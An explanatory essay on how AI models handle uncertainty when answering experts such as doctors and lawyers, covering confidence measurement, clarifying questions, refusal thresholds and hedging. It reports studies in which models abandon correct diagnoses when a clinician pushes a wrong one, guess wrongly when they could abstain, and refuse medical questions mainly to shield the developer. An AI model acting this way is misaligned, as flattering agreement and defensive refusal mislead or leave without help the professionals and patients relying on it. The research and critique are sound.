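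Elish's complaint has little force for a lawyer who cites cases in a filing without reading them, because she could have read them. It is much stronger for a doctor whose hospital has added a model to its prescribing software and expects her to see more patients as a result, if the model gives her a dose with no source or sign of doubt. Her signature makes her responsible for the dose, but she has almost no way to check it. A reply that separates the well-supported adjustment for the kidneys from the guess about the clotting disorder gives her some control over the decision and makes it fairer to hold her responsible for it.

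## What a model can know about its own limits and about the user

Before a model chooses how to answer, it needs to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and who is asking. In an answer about a dose, for example, it can separate the reliable part from the guess only if it can tell which is which. It also can't see the reader, so it can only infer their training.

### Three reasons for being unsure

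A model can be at the edge of its competence for three different reasons, and each calls for a different reply.

The user may have left out facts that affect the answer. The generalist has said that her patient's kidneys are failing, but the dose may depend on how badly and on the patient's weight. The litigator hasn't said whether her client's conduct stopped before the statute came into force. If it continued afterwards, part of the problem she is worried about disappears. Only the user can supply these facts, so the model should ask for them.

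The field itself may be unsettled, as it is on the litigator's point. The model should tell her so and give her the arguments on each side.

Or the model may lack an answer that specialists have. For example, a haematologist could dose the generalist's patient from experience. In such cases the model should look up the answer and decline to answer that point if it finds nothing.

A model can easily mistake its own ignorance for an unsettled field, because both leave it with several plausible answers and no strong reason to prefer one. A confidence of 50% could reflect either. For the generalist, this mistake is much worse than the reverse. If the model reports that experts have not agreed on a dose when a haematologist knows it, she has no reason to call anyone. She loses only ten minutes if the model tells her to call and it turns out that nobody knows the dose. When the model can't tell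 which is the case, it should therefore report that it found no answer, not that none exists.

Searching helps the model tell whether a point of law is unsettled. Two conflicting trial court decisions on the same statute are good evidence that it is, and the model can cite both. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence, since the model may have searched badly.

### What clarifying questions do to the reader

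Asking for a missing fact has a side effect, even though it looks like the safest thing a model can do. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 members of the public everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with a list of firm requirements. Half got the assistant's recommendation straight away, and the other half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which each broke a requirement. One faulty recommendation proposed a two-week installation when the deadline was a week.

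Answering questions made participants more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, as a more persuasive tone does. Those who had answered questions accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% for the other participants, and 52% of the faulty ones, compared with 39%. They also spent less time reading each recommendation, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, yet were more satisfied and felt better understood.

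People who had answered questions were also more likely to accept a mistaken recommendation when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was elsewhere (43%). If the model asks the generalist about kidney function and then gets the kidney adjustment wrong, she may be less likely to notice than if the mistake were about something else.

A doctor checking a dose knows more and has more at stake than someone choosing a lock, so the effect may be smaller for her. But the mistakes in the experiment were fairly easy to catch, because the requirements were on the screen beside the answer. A wrong dose is more like a statement that contradicts its source. In a pilot with 21 people, only one spotted a mistake of that kind, while six spotted a broken requirement.

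When a patient's weight could change the dose, the model should ask the professional for it rather than guess. It should then show how it used the answer, for example by quoting the line of the labelling that it applied to that weight.

### How researchers measure a model's confidence

If a model doesn't know something, can it at least tell that it doesn't? Researchers estimate confidence in three main ways.

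The simplest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model to state it, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "probably". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) treats the percentage and the phrase as separate signals, because models learn from human text, where people mostly express doubt in words. It cites earlier research in which verbal hedges were often better calibrated than other methods that need only one reply and no access to the model's internals.

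Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. If eight out of ten replies give the same dose, the confidence is 80%.

The remaining methods use signals inside the network. A model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it picks one. A researcher can show the model a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and look at the probability of "true" rather than at the word the model prints. Researchers call this probability P(True). They can also train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether an answer is right. A developer can use both methods, but the generalist can't use either from a chat window.

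Researchers often compare methods by their AUROC. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Of the three imaginary models with 15 right answers out of 20, Model A, which used two confidence levels, would score 0.70. Models B and C would score 0.5 because each gave all its answers the same confidence.

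### How well the methods work

A model's stated confidence is often less informative than the probabilities behind it. A yes-or-no verdict, for example, doesn't show whether the model gave "yes" a probability of 51% or 99%. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), models judged answers to mathematics problems. Across six combinations of model and test, their yes-or-no verdicts had an AUROC of between 0.52 and 0.70, while the underlying probability of "yes" scored between 0.70 and 0.87.

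*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, the stated confidence of Google's Gemma 3 27B predicted whether it would answer or abstain (AUROC 0.75) better than whether its answer was right (0.55). The generalist may therefore learn little more from "I'm 90% sure" than that the model was going to answer anyway.

The litigator wants a forecast of what a court will do, so the most relevant evidence for her comes from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). When a forecasting model stated 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right 44% of the time. Confidence estimates from a probe of the same model's internal activity differed from its accuracy by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for its stated confidence.

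In some tests, agreement among repeated answers predicts correctness better than stated confidence does. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement was about twice as good at sorting answers into groups with different success rates, but it took about ten times as much computing. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model has learned the usual dose and doesn't account for the clotting disorder, it may well give the generalist the same wrong number every time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.31 between agreement and correctness on 50 very hard science questions. The correlation for stated confidence was 0.21, but with 50 questions that difference is too small to mean much. No signal was reliable enough to be used alone to decide when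 the model should abstain.

Probes and other trained checks tend to fail when the questions change. In *DECK* (2026), a probe scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on trivia questions like the ones it was trained on, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on a different set. Terven and colleagues trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. On one set of trivia questions, it released 31% of the answers, and 14.5% of those were wrong. A filter based on P(True) released 20%, and 23% of those were wrong. But on a second set of questions, the system with the trained component would have scored better by never answering. This is a problem for the generalist, because a question about a rare combination of conditions is unlikely to resemble the ones used to tune the check.

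A model may also have a usable estimate and fail to act on it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% made almost no difference. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that the answer was correct. In earlier research that Moon cites, larger commercial models abstained more at higher thresholds, but at thresholds of 75% or more they scored worse than a model that always abstained. So if the generalist adds "only answer if you're sure", she can't assume that an answer means the model is sure.

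### How often leading models guess

Most of these experiments used small or older models, partly because researchers can look inside open ones. For the newest commercial models, the best public evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test of factual knowledge in health, law and other fields. The model can't search, and it is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than a wrong answer. A second model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

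Artificial Analysis publishes a hallucination rate, which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that were not correct. The rate therefore measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have abstained or given a partial answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put it at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI's rate had already fallen by then, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

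The published scores for four models are enough to estimate how each would do on 100 questions. The figures are rounded, and the "no full answer" column includes partly correct replies.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No full answer | Share of full answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
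| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Fable gets 31 more questions right than Argon, but it guesses wrongly on 12 of the 21 questions it fails to answer correctly, a rate of about 57% compared with Argon's 4%. A litigator who will read every case the model cites might sensibly prefer Fable. The generalist can't check the part of the dose that matters most, so she might prefer Argon, which leaves half of the questions unanswered and gets only one in 25 of its answers wrong. A low rate of wrong guesses doesn't show that a model knows much, since the very small LFM3-1.7B has a rate of 8%.

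These figures apply to only one of the three reasons for being unsure. Every question in the test has a single correct answer and includes all the facts needed to find it, so the test can't show whether a model would ask for a patient's weight or recognise an unsettled point of law. A product that can search should also do better than a model working from memory.

### When the doctor's opinion steers the model

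Users often give a model their own opinion along with the facts. A doctor might write that she is considering half the usual dose and ask whether that sounds right. Her opinion can change the model's answer.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how a clinician's notes affect models' diagnoses and recommended next steps on 61 case records from the New England Journal of Medicine. They ran 21 configurations of models such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 20 times on each case. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's notes and an instruction to do its own analysis. One set of notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, while the other omitted it and recommended some harmful next steps.

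With the expert's notes, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of that gain must come from copying, since the diagnosis was in the notes. With the misleading notes, they included it 5.4 points less often on average, but the results varied widely, with GPT-4o losing 29.8 points and Gemini 3 Pro almost nothing.

Models repeated the harmful next steps more often than one might expect from the average loss in accuracy. Clinicians had rated how much harm each step could do, and on average, models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 runs. The share fell to 5% when the researchers kept only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs, so agreement among repeated answers can filter out many of these errors. But the filter also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps from the expert's notes.

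In a further experiment, the clinician argued against the model's diagnosis. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on was too reluctant to switch. It accepted wrong arguments only about 6% of the time, but it accepted correct ones only about 27% of the time.

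Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 43% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for the wrong one, and in 74% when she simply asserted it. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned the correct diagnosis more often when the clinician gave reasons. Lopez and colleagues suggest that some models may treat a bare assertion as a clinician's authoritative judgment, but their experiments don't establish the mechanism.

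A model's tendency to agree with its user matters more when the user is an expert, because she is more likely than a lay person to offer a specific opinion and to treat agreement as a second opinion. Suppose a generalist is choosing between two doses and thinks her choice has a 60% chance of being right. If a model that is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to hers, picks the same dose, she can be about 86% sure. But if the model always agrees with her when she is right and agrees 97% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should raise her confidence only to 61%. The two models' replies might be identical, so she couldn't tell from the reply alone how much more confident to be.

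It is still a good idea for her to write down a provisional dose before asking, since this could help her in court, but she should leave it out of her first question. Lopez and colleagues recommend that order for models that tend to conform. She can show the model her reasoning afterwards, since an expert's notes did improve the answers.

The model's developer or the hospital can also help. Lopez and colleagues added a sentence before the clinician's notes stating that she was not confident in her reasoning. Across three models, this recovered most or all of the correct diagnoses lost because of misleading notes, and the benefit of good notes remained. It did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous recommendations.

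### Grounds for believing that the user is a doctor

The model may have three kinds of evidence that the generalist is a doctor.

The first is her own statement, which anybody could type.

How a user asks a question is often better evidence of what she knows than the job title she gives. A question that states the kidney function as a number, names the drug and explains why the usual alternative won't do takes some knowledge to write, and it shows what she understands about this particular problem. But a patient's son could copy the figures from a hospital letter or have another chatbot write the question. A good doctor in a hurry might also type only a few words, so a clumsy question is poor evidence that the user is lying about her job.

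The model has the strongest evidence of her profession when the product has checked her licence. That check doesn't prove that she is the person at the keyboard, or that she has ever treated this clotting disorder.

How much a model should rely on any of this depends on the harm a wrong conclusion would cause. Three examples show why "is she a doctor?" is often the wrong question.

A man says he is a doctor and asks how to dose his mother's blood thinner. If the model accepts his claim, it gives a more technical reply, mostly based on labelling he could have read anyway. The main danger is that he isn't a doctor and the reply omits something every doctor knows, such as which signs of bleeding are an emergency. The model can include that for everybody in one line, which takes a real doctor two seconds to read. If the man asks how to cause a fatal bleed without anyone noticing, his claim to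 be a doctor should carry much less weight, because a lie could kill someone. A real doctor would have no good reason to ask, so even a verified licence shouldn't get him an answer.

A cardiologist with a verified licence asks which epilepsy drug to give a pregnant patient. Her licence could mislead the model more than the man's false claim did. She can read a trial and spot an absurd dose, but she probably can't tell whether a neurologist would consider the recommended drug out of date. The model should address her as a doctor but still spell out the assumptions a neurologist would take for granted. If she suggests a drug, the model should test her suggestion as it would anyone else's.

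A trainee on a night shift who writes "I'm a doctor" is also telling the truth. She can follow the vocabulary, but she may be worse at noticing a wrong answer, as the inexperienced radiologists were in the mammography experiment. She needs more of the reasoning, and the model could suggest that she check the dose with a senior colleague. But it may not know from her message that she is a trainee.

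In both honest cases, the model needs to know whether this person can judge this answer. It could ask if she has used the drug in such a patient before. It can also test everyone's opinion. Lopez and colleagues found that telling a model its user was an inexperienced clinician made it less likely to follow misleading notes, while it still benefited from good ones. If that holds for newer models, a model loses little by analysing an eminent professor's suggestion as carefully as a student's.

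### What expertise should change

A user's expertise should affect how the model explains its answer. With the generalist, it can use the drug's technical name, skip explaining what kidneys do, describe how the body clears the drug, and cite the labelling and the trials directly. A patient who asked the same question would need ordinary words and probably a reference to a leaflet instead of a trial.

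The user's profession should not affect how sure the model claims to be. Suppose its estimate of how a clotting disorder changes the right dose of a drug is close to a guess. It might tell a patient "I don't really know how your clotting problem changes this" and a doctor "I found no data on dosing in this disorder", but both sentences should leave the reader with the same amount of doubt. A model that sounds more certain with doctors because doctors sound certain would mislead the people most likely to act on its answer.

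Facts from an expert may make the model's answer more likely to be right, though her title doesn't. If the generalist reports a test result that the model didn't have, and the result makes the model more confident in its answer, the model should say so.

An expert's opinion is harder to deal with because it can be evidence. Suppose the model alone would give a dose a 70% chance of being right, and a haematologist mentions that she would choose the same dose. The model could reasonably raise its estimate to 85%. But if it reports only the 85%, she may take the figure as independent support for her view and count her own opinion twice. The model should report its original 70% and say separately that her opinion would raise it.

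## Refusing to answer

When a model estimates that its answer may well be wrong, its simplest option is to refuse to answer. Whether refusing helps a professional who is liable for her decision depends mostly on what she does next.

### Refusing by rule, for lack of knowledge, or in part

If the AI refuses because of a rule, such as "I can't give medical advice", the generalist could perhaps get the dose from a product whose developer has switched the rule off. If it abstains because it lacks the knowledge, such as "I don't know how this clotting disorder changes the dose", she would do better to ring a haematologist, since another model may have the same gap.

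The model can also refuse only part of a question, which is usually more useful than refusing all of it. For example, it might adjust a drug dose for a patient's kidney function but decline to adjust it for another disorder. It should put the refusal in the same sentence as the dose, because if the refusal comes three paragraphs later, the professional may mistake the kidney-adjusted dose for the fully adjusted one.

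If the AI leaves out the disorder without saying so, she can't know that it refused anything. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a lie of omission. In one example, a developer tells the model to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. A compliant reply gives the distance in kilometres and mentions that the model can't use miles. Giving kilometres without mentioning the restriction violates the spec, as does refusing to answer.

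OpenAI asks the model to answer as if it did not have the information when a straight answer would reveal something that a higher rule protects, such as a recipe for a chemical weapon. The model might then say "I'm not aware of any such applications", which is a refusal required by a rule but reads as if the model doesn't know. OpenAI expects such prompts to be extremely rare, and a question about the dose of a blood thinner would not be one of them. But developers should be wary of extending the practice, because "I don't know" is useful to a doctor only if it is true.

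### The case for silence

The best argument for refusing is that the generalist can't forget a number once she has read it, while a refusal leaves her own judgment as it was. People tend to adjust from the first figure they see even when they distrust it, which psychologists call anchoring. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. A warning might not protect her either, since the clinicians who judged deliberately wrong recommendations accepted half of them despite trusting them less.

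Refusing to answer a hospital clinician may send her to a better source, such as a pharmacist or the haematologist on call, and she knows how to put the question to them. The patient's son has nobody to ring. Refusing a professional can therefore be easier to justify than refusing a lay person, although her training makes her better at handling an imperfect answer.

Refusing to answer may also matter legally, because it leaves the professional with no recommendation to overrule. Mock jurors judged a doctor more harshly when she had overruled an AI than when it had agreed with her.

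### What silence costs

All this assumes that she goes to the better source and gets an answer in time. At three in the morning the haematologist may take an hour to ring back. She might instead rely on memory, or try a second chatbot that guesses more readily than the first, in which case the refusal has led her to a less careful answer.

Refusing to answer also withholds any useful information the model could have given. A doctor who has been refused five times may stop asking, even about a patient for whom the model would have caught her mistake. Refusals therefore have foreseeable consequences, and Newsroom America reports that under OpenAI's October 2026 revision, minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions.

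### How likely an answer has to be right

Suppose a right answer is worth B more to the generalist and her patient than silence, a wrong one leaves them worse off than silence by L, and the model has a probability p of being right. If she acts on whatever it gives her, answering is worth on average

pB − (1 − p)L

Silence is worth zero, since B and L are both measured from it. Answering is therefore better when the expression is positive, which happens when p is above the answering threshold, L/(B + L). If B is 1 and L is 9, the threshold is 0.9. An answer with an 80% chance of being right would gain 0.8 and lose 1.8 on average, making it 1.0 worse than silence.

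The confidence threshold for answering depends only on the ratio of L, the harm a wrong answer does, to B, the good a right one does. The threshold is 50% if the two are equal, 75% if L is three times B, and 99% if L is 99 times B.

B and L depend on what she would do without the model as well as on the drug. Suppose for simplicity that a dose is either right or wrong, and that a wrong dose does the same harm whoever chose it. If she would find the right dose by herself in nine cases out of ten, a right answer helps only in the tenth case, while a wrong answer does harm in the other nine. That gives the ratio of nine to one and the threshold of 90%. Under these assumptions, the threshold always equals her chance of getting the dose right without the model.

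A 90% confidence threshold for answering suits a generalist who can phone a haematologist. If she were alone and would be right only 60% of the time, the same threshold would withhold many answers better than her own. Delay also lowers the threshold. If waiting an hour for the haematologist does a fifth as much harm as a wrong dose, the threshold falls from 90% to 70%. None of this is in her question, but the model can ask whether a specialist is available.

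### When the professional checks

An accountable expert may catch some of the model's mistakes. Let d be the share of its errors that she catches, and v the cost of checking. Answering is then worth

pB − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − v

B is still 1 and L is still 9 in the table. The figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities for questions like the generalist's.

| What she does with the answer | Cost of checking | Value of answering when p is 0.8 | Answering threshold |
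|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on it unchecked | 0 | −1.00 | 90% |
| Catches half of the errors | 0.1 | −0.20 | 84% |
| Catches 80% of the errors | 0.1 | +0.34 | 68% |
| Catches 95% of the errors | 0.1 | +0.61 | 38% |

At 80% accuracy, answering is better than refusing only if the professional catches at least 61% of the errors. The litigator could easily catch that many in citations. She might reasonably want a list of authorities even if the model were right about fewer than half of them, provided that she will read them. The generalist has little chance of catching an error in the adjustment for the clotting disorder, so for that part she is close to the top row of the table.

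This is a reason to make the calculation separately for each part of a reply. The model may be well above the threshold on the kidneys, where it has good sources and she can spot a mistake, but far below it on the disorder.

### Where the calculation can fail

The formula favors the model because it assumes that an error she catches wastes only the time spent checking, and that she never rejects a right answer.

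Anchoring undermines the assumption about caught errors. She might reject the model's dose as too high and still settle on a higher dose than she would have chosen alone. If each caught error adds an average loss of 1, the value of answering in the third row falls by 0.16. If she also rejects a quarter of the right answers, it falls by another 0.20. Together, these reductions exceed the 0.34 advantage of answering, so silence is very slightly better.

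The clinicians who accepted half of the wrong recommendations also rejected about 16% of the right ones. With those rates and the same penalty for checking, answering at 80% accuracy is worth −0.33. Most of these clinicians were nurses judging diagnoses, so this figure is more a warning than an estimate for doctors.

The professional may also catch a smaller share of errors as the model improves, because the obvious mistakes are likely to disappear first. Suppose the model's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while the share of errors she catches falls from 80% to 50%. The model makes half as many mistakes, but the value of answering rises only from 0.34 to 0.35.

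The calculation also needs a reliable p. Developers can reward a model for abstaining when its confidence is low, but that helps only if its low-confidence answers are more often wrong. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering them. The models' confidence tracked how often they were right on questions close to the training data, but in other domains it tracked how consistently they gave the same answer.

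If the model estimates a 95% chance of being right on a question as unusual as the generalist's, but the true chance is 80%, it will calculate an average gain of 0.5 from an unchecked answer when the actual result is an average loss of 1.0.

### Is no answer better than a hedged wrong one?

OpenAI ranks giving no answer above a hedged wrong answer and below a hedged right one. The formula gives the same order because, in it, a wrong answer can't benefit the professional. She either misses the error and bears the harm, or catches it after spending time checking.

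But the ranking doesn't support refusing whenever the model is in doubt. In the third row of the table, the model does better on average by answering, even though one answer in five will be worse than silence. The ranking is consistent with different thresholds for answering. If a hedged right answer scores 1, silence 0 and a hedged wrong answer −1, the model should answer when its chance of being right is above 50%. If the hedged wrong answer scores −9, the chance must be above 90%.

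An accountable expert would reverse the ranking only if a hedged wrong answer left her better off than no answer. This can happen if the reply contains something useful besides its conclusion, with a value of G. She should prefer the wrong answer when G is greater than (1 − d)L + v. If she catches 80% of errors, G has to exceed 1.9, nearly twice the value of a right answer, which is hard to imagine. If the hedge and her own checking together catch 99%, G only has to exceed 0.19.

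The litigator could meet that condition. Suppose the model tells her that the statute probably doesn't apply and that no appeal court has decided the point, and cites two conflicting trial decisions. An appeal court later rules that it does apply. The prediction was wrong, but she had no reason to treat it as settled, and she cited both decisions in her brief. She would surely prefer that reply to silence. The generalist who receives a wrong dose marked "rough estimate" gets little except a number she can't check, so OpenAI's order is right for her.

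A wrong answer can also be better than what she had planned to do. If she was going to give the ordinary dose, and the model's figure is too high but closer to the correct dose, the patient is better off even if she doesn't catch the error.

OpenAI doesn't apply the order strictly in its own examples. On the hard mathematics problem, a solution that gives a wrong number but flags the assumption behind it is only a minor issue, the same grade as an honest report of failure. This makes sense for a mathematics problem, since the user can examine the assumption and loses little if it is false.

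### NOHARM and the harm of doing nothing

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from Stanford's electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist replies without seeing the patient. The researchers chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and rewrote them so that nobody could identify the patients. Specialists then picked ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. This gave 1,000 variants of the 100 cases.

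In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an immunotherapy infusion. Her next dose is due in two weeks and she wants to continue. Cancelling that dose and referring her urgently to an allergist was a stronger reply than going ahead with a slower infusion and extra drugs to prevent a reaction.

The researchers listed 4,249 actions that a doctor might take across the cases, and three doctors independently rated each one from 1 to 9. A reply made an error of omission if it left out an action they rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one they rated 3 or lower. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors gave the action the most extreme rating. Language models then matched each reply to the list, and their matches agreed with doctors' matches about as well as the doctors' matches agreed with one another.

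The 2026 version of the study focuses on 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before answering. Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates, with no significant differences among them. Every system did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details.

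More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The true share may be somewhat lower, because an action that a reply implied but didn't spell out often counted as missing. The researchers also worked out that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any system they tested.

Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 American generalist physicians each wrote management plans for six cases. They could use internet search and medical references but no AI for two cases, a chat window with GPT-5.4 for two, and anything they liked for the other two. Plans scored higher if they covered the necessary actions and avoided inappropriate ones, with severe errors counting most.

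Doctors scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap between those who used it and those who didn't was larger, but doctors chose whether to use it, so that gap may partly reflect differences between the doctors or the cases. Even with GPT-5.4 available, doctors scored below many AI systems working alone. Those who used it sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, they would have scored higher than either they or GPT-5.4 did.

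### What NOHARM implies for refusal

In the study, "doing nothing" means that nobody treats the patient, whereas a doctor who gets no answer from a model still orders tests, looks things up and rings colleagues. The difference between 37% and 24.6% therefore doesn't show that even the worst model should never refuse.

The condition without AI is a much better guide to how a professional would do after a refusal. Doctors did worse without AI than with access to GPT-5.4, so removing the model entirely does seem to hurt their performance on questions like these. The study doesn't show how selective refusal would affect them. A model that declined to answer only the tenth of questions it was most likely to get wrong might keep most of the benefit, or even increase it.

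The cases were also mostly non-urgent problems in outpatients, while the generalist's patient is on a ward and needs a blood thinner soon, so both delay and a wrong dose could do more damage. The scores compare written plans with experts' lists and don't measure what happened to any patient.

The large share of omissions is more directly relevant. Training a model to drop every doubtful recommendation would target errors of commission, which make up less than a fifth of the severe errors, and could easily add to the omissions.

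It also casts doubt on the nine-to-one ratio. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe errors as 1, 8 and 24. If silence leads only to a mild omission and a wrong answer does severe harm, those weights imply that the AI should answer only when it is at least 96% confident. If the omission would also be severe, the threshold falls to 50%. The researchers chose these weights to keep the ranking of systems stable, so neither percentage is a serious recommendation. But a high threshold makes sense only if silence does mild harm, and in more than a third of these cases the harm from inaction was worse than mild.

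The doctors made too little use of a model whose advice was mostly good. This weakens the case for refusing to answer out of fear that an expert will anchor on any answer a model gives. It also makes answering less valuable than the simple formula implies, because a professional gains nothing from a correct answer she doesn't use.

### Refusing to protect the developer

A doctor practises defensive medicine when she makes a decision mainly to protect herself from a lawsuit. She might order a scan that the patient doesn't need, or turn away a patient whose case is risky. A developer that has its model refuse all medical questions for fear of being sued does something similar to turning the patient away. Both the doctor and the developer reduce their own risk and leave someone else worse off.

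An answer can be in the patient's interest but not the developer's. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1 to the patient and a wrong one is worth −9. The patient then benefits on average if the model answers whenever it is more than 90% likely to be right. A wrong answer might also be worth −9 to the developer, because of damages and bad publicity, but a right one might earn it only 0.1, because it charges very little for each reply. The developer's threshold would then be about 99%. If the model's chance of being right is between these thresholds, refusing serves the developer but leaves the patient worse off. The developer is also unlikely to hear about this harm, since patients will rarely learn that a model declined to answer their doctor's question.

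In the overview of its 2025 Spec, OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among its goals, alongside building useful models and preventing serious harm, and accepts that these goals can conflict. A company may reasonably care about staying in business, but when the generalist reads "I can't give medical advice", she can't tell whether the rule protects her patient or the company.

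The comparison with medicine makes the developer look better than it should in one respect. A surgeon who turns a patient away has at least looked at the case, and the patient can see another surgeon, who may judge the risk differently. The developer writes a rule for every doctor who uses the product without seeing any of their patients.

Fear of liability is also a weaker reason to refuse a professional than to refuse a member of the public, because the developer can argue that the professional should have caught the error. A developer that refuses both should ask whether it would keep the rule if nobody could sue. In the clotting disorder case, it might well still want the model to withhold a dose, because the model can't determine the right one. The model should then tell the professional this, so that she knows to ring the haematologist.

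## Hedging the answer

The generalist learns nothing from a refusal and has to guess how far to trust an unhedged answer. A hedged answer should give her the dose and a good idea of how much to doubt it, and some hedges do this much better than others.

### Four kinds of hedge

Suppose the model's best estimate for her patient is a third of the usual dose. The drug's labelling supports halving the dose for the failing kidneys, but the further cut for the clotting disorder is close to a guess. The model could hedge this answer in four ways.

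| Kind of hedge | What the model writes | What the generalist can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing disclaimer | "Give a third of the usual dose. AI can make mistakes, so check important information." | Nothing new, since the same line appears under every answer |
| Verbal qualifier on the whole answer | "I'm not sure, but I would give a third of the usual dose." | Be more suspicious of this answer than of others, without knowing which part to suspect |
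| Number | "Give a third of the usual dose. I'm about 55% confident." | Compare the figure with her own chance of being right, if she can trust it |
| Mark on the claim in doubt | "Halve the usual dose for the kidneys, as the labelling advises. I would go down to a third for the clotting disorder, but I found no data on that and it is close to a guess." | Check the halving against the labelling, and ask the haematologist how much further to go |

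*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores medical replies from 1 to 5 on how they express uncertainty. A reply that merely suggests consulting a doctor gets a 2. To get a 5, a reply has to separate established conclusions from probable, possible and unresolved ones, explain where the important doubts come from and, where relevant, suggest a next step that would reduce them. The rubric describes a good hedge, but it isn't evidence that doctors make better decisions after reading one.

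### The test of selective effect

Almost any warning can make a reader more cautious, but a useful hedge has to reduce their reliance on wrong answers more than on right ones.

Suppose the model gives the generalist 100 doses, 80 right and 20 wrong. A right dose is again worth 1 more than silence, and a wrong one is worth 9 less. The figures in the table are invented.

| Hedge | Right doses she follows | Wrong doses she follows | Total value compared with silence |
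|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | −54 |
| The same hedge on every answer | 56 of 80 | 10 of 20 | −34 |
| A hedge mostly on wrong answers | 68 of 80 | 6 of 20 | +14 |

The uniform hedge lowers both shares by 20 percentage points. She follows four fewer wrong doses but also 16 fewer right ones, and she would still have done better if the model had given her no doses. If a wrong dose did only as much harm as a right one did good, the uniform hedge would total 46, against 58 for plain answers. With these figures, it beats both plain answers and silence only if a wrong dose does between 4 and 5.6 times as much harm as a right one does good. The selective hedge beats both at either ratio.

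How selectively a model can hedge depends on how well it can identify its own mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC, a measure of this ability, at 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions. By its estimate, a model that is wrong on 25% of questions would have to discard over half of its right answers to reduce its error rate to 5%. If the model hedged those answers instead, over half of its right answers would carry a warning.

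### Hedges in the right and wrong places

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) comes close to measuring selective effect directly. In the experiment, 210 members of the British public viewed recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI which puzzle piece to place but couldn't see what the AI did. The AI chose the right piece only 36% of the time. Participants decided whether to accept each move or step in, for example by asking the AI to explain.

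| What the AI's message contained | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The original message | 79% | 78% |
| Also a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description, and a hedge wherever the model was unsure | 60% | 50% |

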